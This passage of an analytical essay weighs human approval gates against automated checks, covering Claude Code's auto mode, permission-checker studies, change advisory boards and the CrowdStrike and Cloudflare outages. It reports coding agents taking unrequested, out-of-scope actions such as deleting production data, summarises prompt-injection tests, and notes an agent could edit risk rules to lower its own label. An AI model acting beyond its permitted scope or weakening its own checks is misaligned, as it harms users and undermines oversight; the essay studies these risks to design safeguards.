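Reducing the number of requests did not help by itself. A second group saw only the 10 actions a model considered worth asking about, which included all seven that went too far. These participants approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. The requests didn't include the model's reason for flagging each action, so participants may not have realised that it deserved extra attention. Some approvals were probably deliberate. For example, most people in both groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would object to.

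A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time. An organisation that wants a firm limit on some kind of action should therefore forbid it, because a rule to ask first leaves the decision to whoever answers the request.

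### Harm in real sessions

The August post also reports on real use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 for a fully reversible action on the user's own machine to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

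Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These data are observational, because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic advises people to check high-stakes production work personally, so users who follow this advice put their most dangerous sessions in the manual group. That would make manual approval look worse even if it worked just as well.

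The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how many sessions of each kind the system flags. The comparison is a reason to doubt that manual approval is much safer in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

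### Hostile instructions and ambiguous requests

Attackers can hide instructions for an agent in a web page or file, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic has solved the problem.

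The test is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. And the test used only 72 distinct scenarios, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for clean records, 3 / n, attacks could still succeed up to about 4% of the time on new ones.

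Auto mode did much worse in a test of ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested an early version on 128 operations tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Ordinary work presumably contains a smaller share of ambiguous requests, but nobody has measured that share.

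Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. Claude Code had the lowest rate, with 13 of 24, but with so few actions its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to almost three quarters. Stronger models did not consistently do better.

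The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a statement of whose resources the task covered and in which part of the system. With it, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement, they proposed no actions outside the limits in 384 runs.

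Reversibility and privilege are not enough to judge an action. The same deletion may be routine if the files belong to the user but harmful if they belong to a colleague. A team can supply the missing context with little effort by stating in each request which systems the agent may change and listing in its settings which ones count as production.

### Which actions to leave to a person

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were answering one request among many, on a project that wasn't theirs. Nobody has measured how often engineers catch dangerous actions when they check only a handful, on a familiar system. The code-review studies suggest that familiarity helps, and that telling people to look for security problems helps even more, so the advice is reasonable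 although the experiment doesn't directly support it.

Some customers already work this way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed users at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but verifies each action by hand on production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how likely a mistake is and how catastrophic it would be, which is close to comparing c with p × L. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A manual gate is sensible here because nobody can fully undo a sent message.

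A team that adds manual checks should consider how the checks affect one another. If people tire, every additional request lowers d for the requests that matter. Suppose one session in a hundred includes a command that would cause a loss of 10,000 minutes, and that the testers' figures apply. If the user sees only a few requests, checking that command saves an average of 0.01 × 0.17 × 10,000 = 17 minutes per session. If it comes after 50 routine requests, the saving falls to 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5 minutes. The routine requests therefore reduce the saving by 12 minutes, and answering them at six seconds each takes another 5. To be worth asking, they would have to prevent at least 17 minutes of other losses per session, which is unlikely if most of the requests concern actions that anyone could easily undo.

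## Sending major changes to a senior board

Long before coding agents existed, large IT departments had to decide which changes a person should review. For decades, many have sent their riskiest changes to a change advisory board (CAB), a committee outside the team making the change that reviews proposed changes to live systems. Banks and universities still run such boards, and two large datasets provide evidence about how well they work.

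### How a change reaches the board

Many boards follow ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services. ITIL defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, according to AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*. ITIL sorts changes into three types.

A standard change is a routine, low-risk task approved in advance. Metro State's *Change Management*, the university's guide for its staff, requires such a change to have a defined trigger and documented, proven steps. Reed College gives monthly security patching as an example. Its board approves the procedure once, so no one has to approve each month's patch.

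An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for instance to restore a failed service. At Reed, a smaller emergency board approves it, or staff make the change at once and have it reviewed later. In Micro Focus' *Change Management user roles*, the emergency board first checks that the emergency is real, and the ordinary board reviews the change afterwards.

All other changes are normal changes, which range from small upgrades to replacing a bank's payment system. Reed sends all of them to its full board. Other organisations divide them further by risk, as in this example from *Change authorization*, part of the software maker SimpleOne's documentation.

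| Risk level | Who approves the change |
|---|---|
| Low | The person assigned to it |
| Medium | Change managers |
| High | All change managers and the service owner |
| Very high | All change, problem and incident managers, the owners of every related component, and the service owner |

This design sends changes to the board based on their properties and chooses the approvers by their standing in the organisation, combining two ideas that are usually opposed in the debate about oversight. Emory University's *Change Roles and Responsibilities* describes a separate executive board for high-risk changes. The submitter's job level does not matter in these examples, unlike in the rule Amazon reportedly planned.

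However, standing doesn't always mean rank. The largest board in the table includes the owners of the affected components, who probably know them well, and managers who may never have worked on them.

ITIL doesn't require boards either. Metro State's *Change Enablement* explains that ITIL 4 matches the depth of assessment to the risk and encourages organisations to move approval closer to the work, for example to peer review or automated tests. A board may still advise on high-impact changes. A new version of ITIL came out in 2026, but ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reports that the guides to individual practices were unchanged at first, with updates due in the second half of the year.

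### A million changes at UK financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has the best data on what happens to different types of changes. In *Implementing Technology Change*, the FCA (2021) analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019. It also used questionnaires and workshops.

According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, about 1.6% of changes caused an incident. Of the 13,767 incidents, 14% affected customers. The incident rate was 3.8% for major changes, which caused 2,600 incidents, and 1.5% for emergency changes.

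These figures imply about 860,000 changes in total, so the incident rate may leave out part of the million. They also imply that about 68,000 of those changes, or 8%, were major. Major changes caused 19% of the incidents, so a major change was about 2.7 times as likely to cause an incident as any other change.

So the "major" label picks out riskier changes, but not very precisely. Meta's early regression model caught about the same share of incident-causing diffs by holding back only 5% of all diffs. The comparison is rough, because Meta counted only severe incidents and boards may have stopped some bad changes before they could be counted. Firms also use "major" for changes with either a high potential impact or a high chance of failure, so a change can deserve the label because L is large, even if p is ordinary.

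L can be large. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of the most severe ones.

The 1.5% rate for emergency changes is weak evidence against boards. If boards were preventing many incidents, one might expect emergency changes to fail more often, since they often skip the usual checks. But the FCA suggested that firms may be more alert to risk in an emergency, and that the low rate might have to do with an incident already being open. A firm may well record a failed repair under the original incident instead of counting a new one. Emergency repairs may also be smaller than planned changes.

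The FCA reported that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than firms with longer release cycles (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). A plausible reason is that major changes are complex and hard to break into smaller parts, which workshop participants blamed for their failure rate.

But firms that released changes frequently also used more public cloud services and less old technology, according to Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) in *Implementing Technology Change*. The sample was also small: King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, which implies only about 25 to 30 firms. With so few firms, a correlation has to reach almost 0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The data are much stronger on differences between types of change,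 with hundreds of thousands of cases, than on differences between firms.

### What a 90% approval rate can mean

The FCA found that change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that in some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". In *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021), Osborne Clarke calls it rubber-stamping and suspects that firms overrated their own ability to assess major changes.

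A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a board is careless, because most major changes are fine. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and rejects 100, and 34 of the 900 that go ahead (3.8%) cause an incident. The board's catch rate depends on how many of the 100 rejected changes would also have caused an incident, which nobody knows.

| Share of rejected changes that were harmful | Harmful changes stopped | Harmful changes let through | Catch rate |
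|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (no better than chance) | 4 | 34 | 10% |
| 20% | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| 100% (every rejection correct) | 100 | 34 | 75% |

A board that rejects changes at random can have the same approval rate as one that stops three quarters of the harmful changes. The random board would turn away 96 harmless changes to stop four harmful ones.

If eight members spend six minutes on each change, the review takes 48 minutes of staff time. The board that is always right stops one harmful change in every ten it reviews, so it saves time overall if the average incident would take up more than 8 hours of staff time. For the board that rejects at random, the average incident would have to take up more than about 210 hours. A failed change to a bank's core systems could easily take up more than that, so even a poor board might be better than no review. But a bank could also ask someone who knows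 the system to review the change, probably in less than 48 minutes and without waiting for the next meeting.

A board that rejects nothing may still prevent harm, because teams that expect awkward questions may test more carefully, write a better rollback plan, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. If 30 teams in 1,000 withdraw a harmful change for this reason, the board has prevented 30 incidents. This benefit comes from having to explain the change to someone, and it's unclear whether that person needs to be senior.

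The FCA suggested another possibility, that boards act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. An air traffic controller rarely forbids a flight, but keeps two planes from using the same runway at once. A board can move one team's database upgrade so it doesn't coincide with another team's release. This could matter a good deal, since Moyle and colleagues report that dependence on other projects was the most consistent threat to successful change. Rescheduling doesn't count as a rejection, so the approval rate doesn't measure how well boards schedule changes.

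A firm can find out which of these explanations fits its own board by counting how many proposals teams withdraw or alter in the week before a meeting, and how many the board reschedules. It could also add a few proposals with planted faults to the agenda and count how many the board notices, much as the Claude Code team tests its AI reviewer on past incidents. A board that approved everything, rescheduled nothing and missed the planted faults would be hard to defend.

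### DORA's surveys of software teams

The second set of data comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), the latest in six years of surveys, which drew on almost 1,000 responses. DevOps means joining the work of writing software with the work of running it. The researchers found respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably favours organisations that already know about DevOps.

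For their main application, respondents reported how often their organisation releases changes, how long a change takes to go live, how long it takes to restore the service after a failure, and what percentage of changes fail. DORA then grouped respondents with similar answers. The elite group, 20% of respondents, released several times a day and reported that 0–15% of changes failed. The low group, 12%, released between once a month and once every six months and reported that 46–60% failed.

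In the survey, respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the low group if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a CAB, or from a senior manager. Those with a clear approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes.

It did find support for the idea that extra approvals indirectly make matters worse. When approval is slow, teams release their work in larger batches, which have more ways to fail. This fits the finding on release sizes at UK financial firms, though both findings are correlations.

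Earlier surveys gave similar results. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book that summarises DORA's research from 2014 to 2017, reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery and was not correlated with the failure rate. The 2019 report states that heavyweight approvals were "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which would mean that boards were associated with fewer failures. This is probably an error, since it contradicts both the book and the report's own conclusion.

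The difference is less dramatic than the figure of 2.6 suggests. Suppose half of the respondents had a board or something like it. About 17% of those with a board would then be in the low-performing group, compared with about 7% of those without. Five out of six organisations with a board would still be outside that group.

### Did the boards cause the slow delivery?

DORA surveyed each respondent once, so the data cannot show whether the boards or the problems came first. DORA warns that organisations often react to failed releases by adding approvals. That would be a reason to expect boards at troubled organisations even if boards do no harm.

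Some of the link also follows from how DORA measured performance. Two of its four measures are how long a change takes to go live and how often changes are released. A board that meets once a week adds three or four days to an average change, so an organisation with a board will score worse on speed almost by definition. The result for clear processes has a similar weakness. DORA counted a process as clear if team members were confident of getting changes approved "in a timely manner", and people whose changes go live quickly are likely to say they are confident.

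The finding on failures doesn't have this problem, so it matters most. But it relies on what people remember about their own organisation's failures. Organisations with fragile systems may also be more likely to adopt a board. If so, they would have had more failures without it, and an equal failure rate could mean that the board helps. DORA took account of industry and company size, which only partly addresses this.

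The statistical evidence is also weaker here than for most of DORA's results. The link between change approval and delivery performance met the conventional threshold, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong less than one time in 20. Most of the other links met a threshold of one in 1,000.

*Accelerate* calls approval by an outside body "worse than having no change approval process at all", which goes much further than the evidence allows. The surveys compare organisations with different processes, but they don't track what happens when an organisation removes its board. Johnston repeats the claim approvingly in a blog post for Kosli, which sells software that automates compliance checks.

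### Who should look at the high-risk changes

The data support sorting changes by risk more strongly than they support sending the risky ones to distant senior approvers. Major changes at UK financial firms caused incidents at well over twice the rate of other changes, so reviewers have more problems to find in them. Neither the FCA nor DORA produced evidence that senior boards find those problems, though the evidence doesn't show that boards miss them either. Boards certainly take up people's time and delay changes.

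DORA's advice follows this division. It recommends peer review and automated tests for individual changes, and flagging high-risk changes early so that they get additional scrutiny. It objects to boards because people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do. The code-review studies are consistent with this concern, since reviewers who knew a file caught more of its security defects.

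An organisation could therefore keep its risk levels but have different people approve changes at the highest level. A change to the payment system, for example, would go to two engineers who work on payments and one from each system that depends on it. The organisation would choose them for their knowledge rather than their title, though some would be senior.

DORA still considers the board useful for coordinating teams, improving the approval process, and deciding business trade-offs. Whether to launch before a holiday with a known fault depends partly on money and reputation, so a senior manager should decide. Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021) also supports keeping boards, and calls for better use of them for major changes and automated approval of smaller ones.

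A large firm could test the alternatives by sending half of its major changes, chosen at random, to the board and the other half to a small panel of engineers who know the affected systems. If one group had the FCA's incident rate of 3.8% and the other had half that, about 1,200 changes in each group would usually be enough to show the difference. The average firm in the FCA's sample made roughly 2,700 major changes a year, so a firm of that size could have an answer within a year. Every change would still be reviewed, which should make the trial easier to defend to a regulator.

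### When AI increases the number of changes

DORA's more recent work is about AI and is only indirectly relevant to boards. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and concluded that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises that AI improves delivery throughput but often reduces stability. In May 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. The podcast DevOps Paradox, in *DOP 365* (2026), summarises it as warning that AI increases the chaos in organisations that lack clear workflows and strong reviews.

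These findings relate AI use to performance and don't compare boards with other kinds of approval. They do suggest that boards will have more changes to consider and more reason to worry about them.

A board can't easily keep up with such growth. Suppose it meets for two hours a week and spends six minutes on each change, which allows 20 changes. If agents raise the number to 30, about the same growth as Meta saw in changes per developer, the board can either spend four minutes on each or let the queue grow by ten changes a week. With the second option, the queue would hold about 130 changes after three months, and a new one would wait more than six weeks. Teams would then have a reason to combine several changes into one proposal, creating the large batches that DORA warns about. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, lists small batches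 and reliable rollbacks among the 2025 report's main protections against instability.

Under ITIL's model of standard changes, a board that has repeatedly approved the same kind of change without trouble can approve the procedure once and stop discussing each case. Similarly, Meta's engineers approve a script and then let its edits skip later checks.

An agent's work fits this category less well, because its steps can vary between runs. To pre-approve such work, a board would have to approve limits rather than steps. The limits could include which systems the agent may touch and which tests the result must pass. DORA suggests measuring the percentage of changes at each risk level (low, medium and high) that still need manual approval. If most low-risk changes still need it, the board has probably approved too few procedures in advance.

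## Who assigns the risk label, and what happens when it is wrong

A board that approves routine changes in advance and a tool that exempts low-risk ones both depend on a risk label. If a dangerous change is labeled low-risk, it gets no more review than a spelling correction. The label can come from four sources, and each misses different risks.

| Source of the label | What it rests on | What it tends to miss | Who can push it down |
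|---|---|---|---|
| The submitter, or the agent that wrote the change | Knowledge of what the change is for | Effects the submitter doesn't know about | Submitters who want to avoid a wait |
| Fixed rules | File paths and access rights | What the edit does, and anything not on the list | Whoever writes the list, or puts code in an unlisted file |
| A statistical model | Measurable features of past changes that caused incidents | New kinds of failure, and often the size of the loss | Authors who learn what lowers the score |
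| A language model | The text of the change and its description | Systems that the text doesn't mention | Authors of reassuring descriptions, and attackers who hide instructions |

### How each kind of label performs

Submitters usually know most about a change, but a high-risk label slows them down. Stark reports that engineers at Ona, a company whose agent reviews every pull request, can't classify their own changes as low-risk. Before writing this policy, Ona spent two weeks tracking pull requests on which the human reviewer added nothing beyond an approval. These were small changes that passed their tests and touched no infrastructure or sensitive code. But a silent approval can also mean the reviewer barely looked, so this method could put some risky changes in the low-risk tier.

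An agent has no reason to understate a change's risk to avoid a review queue, but it rates the risk using the same understanding of the code that it used to make the change. If it overlooked a system that depends on the edited file, it will probably overlook that system again when it rates the risk.

Fixed rules leave less room for argument. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes a software company's list of high-risk file paths, which covers infrastructure settings, database migrations, login tokens and the outside software its products depend on. One matching file makes the whole pull request high-risk. The rule is easy to apply and audit, but everything else counts as low-risk, including a sensitive feature in a new folder, until someone adds that folder to the list.

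A statistical model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to list. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, of which 149 had caused incidents. The model received no information about the submitter, partly for privacy. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, six labelled examples and asked it to rate the risk of the changes directly. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

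| | Incident-causing changes flagged (of 149) | Safe changes flagged (of 2,831) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | about 117 | about 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 116 | about 620 |

The statistical model and the language model caught nearly the same number of harmful changes, but the language model raised far more false alarms. Newer language models may do better. The statistical model was less precise on public code from Apache projects, where about three in ten of its flags were wrong. Incidents were common in the Prime Video data, at one change in 20. At Meta, about two diffs in a thousand cause an outage. In 10,000 diffs there, a model with the same error rates would flag about 16 of the 20 harmful ones, along with 33 harmless ones. Meta's Diff Risk Score catches over 40% of outages when it flags the riskiest tenth of diffs.

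Language models are better at identifying what a change touches than at predicting whether it will fail. Vercel has a Gemini model label each pull request HIGH or LOW. The model must quote lines from the change before it gives a label, so that it bases the label on the code and not on the title. It labels 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes HIGH, but only 0.2% of styling changes. The remaining 7% of data integrity changes and 8% of security changes are labeled LOW, although a separate rule sends changes to certain protected files to a person regardless of the label.

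Engineers at Vercel can click "Incorrect?" beside a label, and the company adds confirmed mistakes to the classifier's tests. These reports are probably skewed toward labels that were too high, because an engineer whose harmless change is held up by a HIGH label has a reason to click, while one whose risky change got a LOW label can merge it without reporting the mistake. A team that corrects its classifier only from such reports may therefore make it more lenient over time.

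A correct label doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The only change that caused an incident during Vercel's trial was labeled HIGH, and a person reviewed and approved it. Reviewers may need to know where the risk lies as well as how high it is. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* tested a tool that highlights the two passages a risk model weighted most heavily. Those passages made up about a quarter of the changed lines and covered the lines responsible for an outage 54% of the time.

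### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The companies in the next two cases both had strict gates for software and much weaker ones for configuration, the data that tells software how to behave. Neither company blames AI-written code, but the labelling mistakes would have been the same whoever wrote the changes.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program whose sensor runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the sensor go first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers can also stay one or two versions behind. Updates that describe new attack techniques skipped these stages. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data and stressed that such content "is not code or a kernel driver".

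On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the definition for this type of update, which listed 21 input fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The July update required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist. Because the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

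The label "configuration data" described the type of file correctly but left out the three properties that matter, which are scope, privilege and reversibility. The update went to every Windows computer that was online with a recent sensor, and a program with very high privilege acted on its contents. The update was also hard to reverse. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that protected only computers that had not yet received it. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

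CrowdStrike released the update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. Four successes are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of about one in two. None of the four had used the last field, so they provided no evidence about it.

A more senior approver would probably not have found the mismatch. The update complied with its definition, and only a comparison of that definition with the sensor's code revealed the error. Someone who had written that part of the sensor might have noticed, whatever their rank. A senior engineer could more plausibly have asked why the update had to reach everyone at once, but that is a question about the release process, which a company needs to answer only once rather than for each update.

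### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the outage began with a change to database permissions. Users could already reach certain tables indirectly, and the change made that access explicit. One automated query had been written on the assumption that only one set of tables would be visible. After the change, it returned duplicates, which went into a file used to detect bots. The file grew past a fixed limit, and the software that routes customers' traffic failed when it loaded the file.

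A reviewer checking privilege would have found little to object to, since the change gave users almost no new access. Everyone missed the change's scope, which includes everything that uses its output. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but the query ran every five minutes and sent its file to the entire network.

Introducing the change gradually also made the fault harder to find. The query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They took almost three hours to stop the bad files, and only minutes more to restore a good one. A change that is easy to undo can still cause a long outage if nobody knows it is the cause.

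A senior approver would have helped only if they happened to know about the bot-detection query. An engineer from the team that owned the query was the most likely person to see the problem, but there was no obvious reason to ask that team about a database permission. A scheduled job produced the faulty file, so a rule based on who submitted a change could not have applied to it.

The December outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were increasing a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and they released that change in stages. When an internal testing tool did not support the new limit, they switched the tool off, believing it had no effect on customers. This second change went through a system that updates every server within seconds, and triggered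 a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

The change that caused the outage was one the engineers considered harmless, while the one they treated as risky did no harm. They had followed the standard procedure, although nobody had used it on this type of rule before. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a reliability blog, calls the protective work exactly what customers would hope for from such a company. A senior approver would probably have agreed and signed. The best chance of preventing the outage was that an approver might have remembered that the instant-update system was already under review after the November outage, and asked for a slower release.

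Cloudflare's remedy relied on gradual releases and written rules rather than senior sign-off. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised to release configuration in stages, as the company already did with software. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that the work was complete and that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic rollback. It has also turned practices that "previously lived in the heads of senior engineers" into written rules. An AI reviewer checks all code against them, and any departure requires additional manual review. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both outages. That claim is easier to make because the rules were written afterwards, but they do let people use expert knowledge without waiting for an expert.

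Risk models can have the same gap between code and configuration. *Diff Risk Score* (2025), a summary of a post by Meta, lists configuration changes among the planned extensions to the company's risk score.

### Why size is a poor substitute for scope

A label based on the size of a change would probably have rated both companies' faulty changes as low risk. CrowdStrike's fault was in one field of a data file, and in December Cloudflare's engineers only switched off a tool.

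The Prime Video study also found size to be a weak guide. Kurup and colleagues scored each version of their model from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines missed incidents and false alarms. The model scored 0.57 using only measures of volume, such as lines added and files changed, and 0.81 using only measures of the code's structure, such as its complexity. However, the researchers averaged many of their measurements across the files in a change, so an edit to 100 files could look much like an edit to one. This probably made size look less useful than it is. Earlier research found size to be a strong predictor of defects.

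People check long changes badly, so size is a good reason to raise a change's risk label, though not to lower it. Vercel marks any pull request with 100 or more files as HIGH.

A size limit also encourages people to split their work. This is often good practice, and the screen that shows engineers their Diff Risk Score displays a recommendation to make smaller changes when a diff is unusually long. GitHub's "stacked" pull requests divide a large change into an ordered series for separate review. Each piece is easier to understand, but labeling the pieces separately can hide their combined effect.

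Suppose a change has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 minutes, and a 15-minute review catches 70% of harmful changes. The review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 140 minutes, far more than it takes. Now suppose an agent splits the change into 20 pieces, each with a 0.1% chance of causing the same loss. Reviewing one piece saves an average of only 7 minutes, less than the review takes, so every piece qualifies to skip review, although the total risk is about the same. Reviewing all 20 separately would take 300 minutes, more than it saves. It is better to review the whole series once, even if that takes an hour.

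Feature flags create a similar gap. Vercel's LOW category includes features whose flag is off, which is reasonable because no user can reach them. But if several LOW changes build a new payment page behind a flag, the one-line change that switches on the flag releases the whole page. The organisation has to give that change the label the whole page would get. More generally, it can group changes from the same task or agent session and give each one the tier that the combined change would get.

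### When similar models write and rate the change

AI systems increasingly check each other's work. Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, cites research by Duma and colleagues showing that most AI-written pull requests get no review and that other agents do most of the reviews that take place. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's reviewer has fully reviewed pull requests from Copilot's own agent since August 2026. Copilot can also approve them if an administrator allows it. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

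An invented example shows how much a shared error could matter. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful changes, and the model that rates them wrongly labels 10% of harmful changes as low-risk. If the rating model's mistakes are independent of the agent's, about two harmful changes get through. But if ten of the harmful changes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, all ten may get through, plus about one of the others.

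The objection is stronger against AI review than against AI labelling. A reviewer has to find the fault, and a model that shares the author's misunderstanding won't find it. A rater can recognise that a change affects the login code without noticing anything wrong with it. A team can therefore limit the harm from shared misunderstandings by having the model label what a change affects, not how likely it is to be correct. This doesn't help if both models miss a dependency, as Cloudflare's engineers did in November.

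Shared errors also happen without AI. CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved the faulty update because both were based on the same wrong definition, which specified 21 inputs from the sensor. The company now also tests each update in the part of the sensor that will read it, a check that doesn't depend on the definition being right.

Bhati recommends combining different kinds of evidence in the same way. A high-risk change might need tests, automated security checks, review by the code's owner and a canary release. Adding more AI reviewers helps less unless they miss different things. In November 2026, GitHub rebuilt Copilot's review to combine what it calls independent AI reviewers (Releasebot, *GitHub Release Notes*, 2026). Pairing a person with an AI may not solve the problem either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in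 which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

### Protecting the rules and handling unknown cases

An agent that can edit the classification rules can lower the risk label on its next change. Mirage's list of high-risk paths therefore includes the list itself and the scripts that enforce it. Any edit to them needs approval from a person other than the author.

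The label also has to be updated as the change is revised. Otherwise, someone could get approval for a harmless draft and then add something dangerous. Mirage reclassifies a pull request as it develops, and GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when new commits arrive.

Unknown cases should go to the higher tier. Mirage treats anything short of a clear approval from its AI reviewer as a rejection, and Vercel sends a pull request to a person if its classifier fails or returns an invalid answer. But both companies also have a less cautious default. Mirage treats a file that matches nothing on the list as low-risk, and Vercel's classifier chooses LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. Such evidence can be missing even when a change is risky, as it was for Cloudflare's engineers in December.

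A safer design lists what is known to be harmless and treats everything else as high-risk. RADAR works this way when it accepts only edits in recognised safe categories, as does Copilot's approval feature when an administrator limits it to certain paths. This design causes more unnecessary reviews, especially at first, but people will notice those and ask for additions to the list, whereas nobody complains when a dangerous change goes through quickly.

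### Auditing the low tier

Counting reverts misses some wrong labels, because a mislabelled change may still work. During Vercel's trial, 671 pull requests labelled low-risk skipped review and none had to be reverted. This is good evidence that the tier was safe in ordinary use, but a rewritten login page mislabelled LOW would also count as a success as long as it worked.

An organisation can find such cases by having people relabel a random sample of low-tier changes without seeing the original labels. If 2% of labels are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. If only one label in 1,000 is wrong, 150 checks will probably find no mistakes, so a team should also check every low-tier change involved in an incident.

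Vercel's voluntary reviews are not a substitute. Engineers still had 43% of low-risk pull requests reviewed, but they chose which ones, and 70% of those reviews contained no comments.

Every week, a person at Mirage reviews all the changes that only an AI approved, not just a sample, and the company uses any gaps to improve its tools. Changes can merge without waiting for this review, but someone still has to do it. That may become impractical as agents produce more changes, whereas a random sample can stay the same size.

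### Releasing in stages so that a wrong label costs less

Staged release limits the damage even when every earlier check has failed. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Releasing it to the company's own staff first might have exposed the fault before any customer received the update. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages, with a waiting period after each one, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

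Releasing a change in stages also makes its risk label less important. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 minutes. Without stages, a review that catches 70% of harmful changes saves an average of 70 minutes, so wrongly skipping it is a serious mistake. If a 1% release reveals the fault and engineers roll it back, the loss falls to about 100 minutes, and the review would have saved an average of less than one minute.

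This depends on the fault showing up early, in something engineers are watching. Cloudflare's permission change didn't meet that condition, because the company released the database change in stages but not the resulting file. Cloudflare says its system would now detect a similar bot-detection file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. But a security company that takes a day to release protection against a new attack leaves its customers exposed for that day. Stages of a few minutes may be a reasonable compromise, because both the CrowdStrike and the December Cloudflare faults appeared almost at once.

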